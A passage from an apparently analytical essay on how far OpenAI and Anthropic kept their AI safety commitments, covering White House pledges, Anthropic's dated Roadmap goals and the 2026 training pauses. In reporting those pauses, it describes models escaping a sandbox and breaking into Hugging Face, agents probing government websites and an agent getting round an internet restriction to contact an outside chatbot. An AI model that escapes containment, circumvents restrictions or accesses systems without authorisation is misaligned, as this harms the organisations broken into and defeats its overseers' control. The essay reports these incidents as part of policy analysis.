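OpenAI partly did what it had promised. It stopped some work while it was still unsure whether Astra had crossed the threshold, as a cautious reading of the framework would suggest. But the stop lasted only a few weeks, and OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were good enough. The 2023 rules would have required it to rate the remaining risk as Medium or lower before releasing Astra, while the 2025 rules require only that the safeguards be sufficient. OpenAI would still have chosen the rating itself under the older rules, but it would have had to publish it, and outsiders could have disputed it.

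The threshold may not have been the main reason for the pause. In July, OpenAI models had escaped a sandbox (an isolated environment for testing) and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Astra was not involved. But OpenAI had just lost control of other models, so it had good reason to be careful with the more capable Astra, whatever its framework required. The incident and the threshold became relevant within a few weeks of each other, so it is impossible to say what OpenAI would have done in response to only one of them.

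### What companies promised the White House

Promises about current work can be hard to check, as can longer-term promises about distant models. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and most of these commitments applied to the companies' current work. For example, the companies agreed to test models before release and to invest in protecting unreleased model weights.

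In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about keeping eight such commitments. The average score was 53%. For the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on that commitment.

These scores depend on both what companies did and what they disclosed, so they don't show that companies kept about half their promises or did almost nothing to protect their weights. A company would score 18% if it took 90% of the expected measures and described a fifth of them, or if it took 18% and described them all. Disclosing details of a security system can also help people who want to break into it, which Anthropic gives as one reason for removing passages from the public version of its Roadmap.

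But complete silence is hard to justify on those grounds. Anthropic's description of its planned ASL-3 safeguards listed 17 kinds of security measure without giving sensitive details, and any company could publish a similar list. A zero therefore shows that a company has not publicly accounted for its promise, though it may have kept it. It also shows that a commitment about the present can be as hard to verify as one about a future model.

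### Goals with dates

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, introduced with version 3.0, is the best available record of dated safety goals. Anthropic calls the goals non-binding, but it publishes a target date for each, sometimes states how confident it is of success, and later reports the result. The table covers every goal in *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of goals it has completed or substantially changed, and counts the two long-term security projects separately. Dates without a year are in 2026.

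| Goal | Set | Target | Stated confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a report on how long to keep customers' data | 19 February | 1 April | High | Completed 29 March |
| Choose and start one to three long-term security projects | 19 February | 1 April | High | Two under way by 2 April |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 19 February | 1 July | Not stated | Recorded as complete on 8 July |
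| Plan how the company could work under extreme security | 2 April | 15 May, later 30 September | Not stated | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 2 April | 30 September | Not stated | Achieved |
| Check that training and models follow Claude's constitution | 19 February | 1 October | High or moderate, depending on the part | Partly achieved, then retired on 19 October |
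| Build a better internal method for finding jailbreaks | 19 February | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Completed 6 October |

The goal with the longest deadline went best. Anthropic wanted an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It had described this as a research problem whose progress might be hard to predict, but it met the goal 87 days early.

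To test the method, Anthropic compared its automated system with submissions to bounties it had run between April and September. The comparison covered 24 combinations of eight questions that participants had tried to make the model answer and three generations of classifiers. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 combinations and equalled it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months.

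This is a strong result on Anthropic's own test, but the original goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, and the published comparison covers only the biological classifiers. Success required Anthropic's findings to be more substantial overall, and Anthropic itself judged that they were. It plans to publish more details, and until it does, outsiders cannot check how it scored the jailbreaks.

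Anthropic postponed one of the goals with a short deadline. In April, it gave itself about six weeks to list what it would need for extreme security and estimate the costs. Ten days before the deadline, it moved the date back by four and a half months because it wanted staff to work on more immediate security improvements. The delay doesn't necessarily mean that anyone had misjudged how long the work would take.

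Anthropic also doubted in May that isolated computer networks would be feasible within the next one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. That is less than isolating all the company's research, but some of the work was evidently more feasible than Anthropic had expected, which is the opposite of the error the planning fallacy predicts.

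The most awkward result concerns Anthropic's goal for Claude's constitution, a document describing how the company wants its model to behave. Anthropic kept the public version up to date and tested its models against it. It also started checking a sample of its training data for conflicts with the document, but reasonably stopped doing this routinely because its existing reviews already caught everything the new check found. However, Anthropic admitted that it had not tested its arguments for the model's safety as extensively as it had intended. It retired the whole goal 18 days after the target date without setting a new alignment goal.

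Some goals are almost impossible to miss because a developer can meet them by deciding not to act and saying so. Anthropic had six weeks after the report on customers' data to announce either a new goal or its decision not to set one. It chose not to set one, which met the requirement. By 15 January 2027, it must publish either a proposal for controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one.

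The Roadmap looks fairly reliable so far, but seven results are too few to show much. Even on a generous count, six of the seven goals were met. If each goal had a 70% chance of being met and the results were independent, six or more successes would still occur about a third of the time. The goals were also all due in less than a year, and Anthropic chose them after asking staff what was achievable. Their success tells us little about promises that depend on solving a much harder problem several years from now.

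### Pauses that nobody had promised

In the second half of 2026, both companies slowed some of their work even though no earlier commitment clearly required them to. OpenAI had not declared any model Critical when it announced its August pause, so its framework did not strictly require even that pause.

| Company and month | What it paused or delayed | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
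| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks | Security and safety concerns after the July incident |
| Anthropic, August | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Unauthorised actions by its models |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it is confident in added safeguards | Unauthorised actions by its agents |
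| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given | The model's unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of safety |

Anthropic disclosed its first pause at the end of August. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, links it to two incidents that the company had reported in late July. Its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests that mistakenly gave them internet access. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. This was also an if-then commitment, but staff could start working towards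 its condition immediately.

OpenAI's September pause also followed incidents. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns.

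Anthropic's November delay is different because no particular incident caused it. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". News organisations disagreed about what the company had delayed. A summary of Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay to a model's release, whereas the WPXI story describes a delay to training. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports both a later start to training and a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

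Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* offers the most plausible explanation, which is that Anthropic made two separate decisions. It delayed the start of pretraining by six weeks, from November to January, and it postponed the general release of some models until its systems for detecting misuse improved. Smaller research projects continued.

How much six weeks matters depends on what it is compared with. Amodei calls the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimated in the same month that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a company working at double speed stopped completely for six weeks, it would still do in one year what used to take 92 weeks, or 77% more than before. Anthropic will lose less than six weeks of work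 because its other research continues.

Anthropic also does less on its own than it wants the law to require of all developers. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, but Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. It took the same approach in version 3.0 of its policy, recommending strict rules for the industry but adopting weaker ones itself while its rivals remain unrestricted.

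In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's steps as voluntary and unilateral. He still considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever believed that AI could not be built safely. This new if-then promise is even less specific than the one Anthropic withdrew in February, because it has no capability threshold or list of safeguards. Zvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain how he would discover that he was wrong.

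### Karnofsky's prediction

In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe a policy like Anthropic's would lead any frontier company to significantly slow its AI development unilaterally. Six months later, two frontier companies had paused some training. Those pauses count against a loose version of his prediction, that competition makes it practically impossible for a leading company to slow down at all.

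Karnofsky's actual claim has fared better. Anthropic and OpenAI paused after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and Anthropic presented its November delay as a voluntary step towards the laws it wanted. The hardest case to reconcile with his claim is OpenAI's decision on 7 August to stop some work on Astra when it could not rule out Critical capabilities. OpenAI appears to have acted on its framework, but it is debatable whether this was a significant slowdown, since the model was on its way to customers within four weeks.

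By mid-August the leading developers had signed a joint letter on "pacing" the frontier, according to Axios, so the companies did not slow down entirely alone either. A company has less to lose by pausing if it expects its rivals to slow down as well.

### Feasibility, competition, evidence and incidents

The best explanation for the abandoned security promises is that developers misjudged what was feasible. Anthropic faced the same rivals when it built its jailbreak protections as when it gave up on protecting its weights from states, so competition alone cannot explain why it kept one goal and dropped the other. Blocking jailbreaks was difficult but possible, while nobody knew how to secure the weights against states without years of delay. But "misjudged" may be too kind, because Karnofsky and some outside critics had doubted from the start that this was possible.

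Competition matters more for the pause commitment. A company can always stop training, so the commitment was feasible in the ordinary sense, but Anthropic might have lost its position by keeping it. Competition does not explain the timing, though, because rivals already existed in 2023, which is why the first version had an escape clause. The November delay also suggests the pressure is not overwhelming. Anthropic announced it 11 days after listing on the stock market, and its shares rose 15.9% that day. Share prices can move for many reasons on a given day, but investors did not treat the delay as a disaster.

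New evidence explains some smaller changes well, such as the end of the routine check on training data. It is a less convincing reason for dropping the pause commitment. By February 2026, Anthropic had learned mainly that dangerous capabilities were hard to confirm or rule out. Someone could take that as a reason for more caution, as aysja did, or for more flexibility, as Karnofsky did.

The August and September pauses came soon after incidents, which explain them better than any written commitment does. An incident is much harder to dispute than a threshold. Once models had entered other companies' computers, nobody had to decide whether a test result was close enough to a threshold. But developers who rely on incidents slow down only after something has gone wrong. In November Anthropic denied that a particular incident had prompted its decision, though four months of bad news and growing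 public pressure could still have influenced it.

The record is also consistent with the idea that distant promises are less reliable. Anthropic met most of its goals for the next few months, met the ASL-3 commitment after narrowing it, and withdrew the pause commitment before it came due. But the distant promises were also the most difficult and expensive, so distance, difficulty or expense could explain the pattern.

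A commitment that comes due soon is not necessarily easy to keep. Within the Roadmap, where all the goals were meant to be achievable, a goal ten months away was met and one six weeks away slipped. A promise can also weaken almost immediately if keeping it could hurt the developer's business. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators working within the company "employee-like access". It had begun working with such evaluators by November, but Zvi writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving them the full access it had promised, because the companies wanted to protect trade secrets. If he is right, competition weakened Anthropic's promise within about two months.

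Anthropic's next large security goal will be a better test. By May 2026, the company had set a goal of completing "a strong majority" of a long list of improvements across the company by July 2027. The work is difficult, but staff considered it possible.
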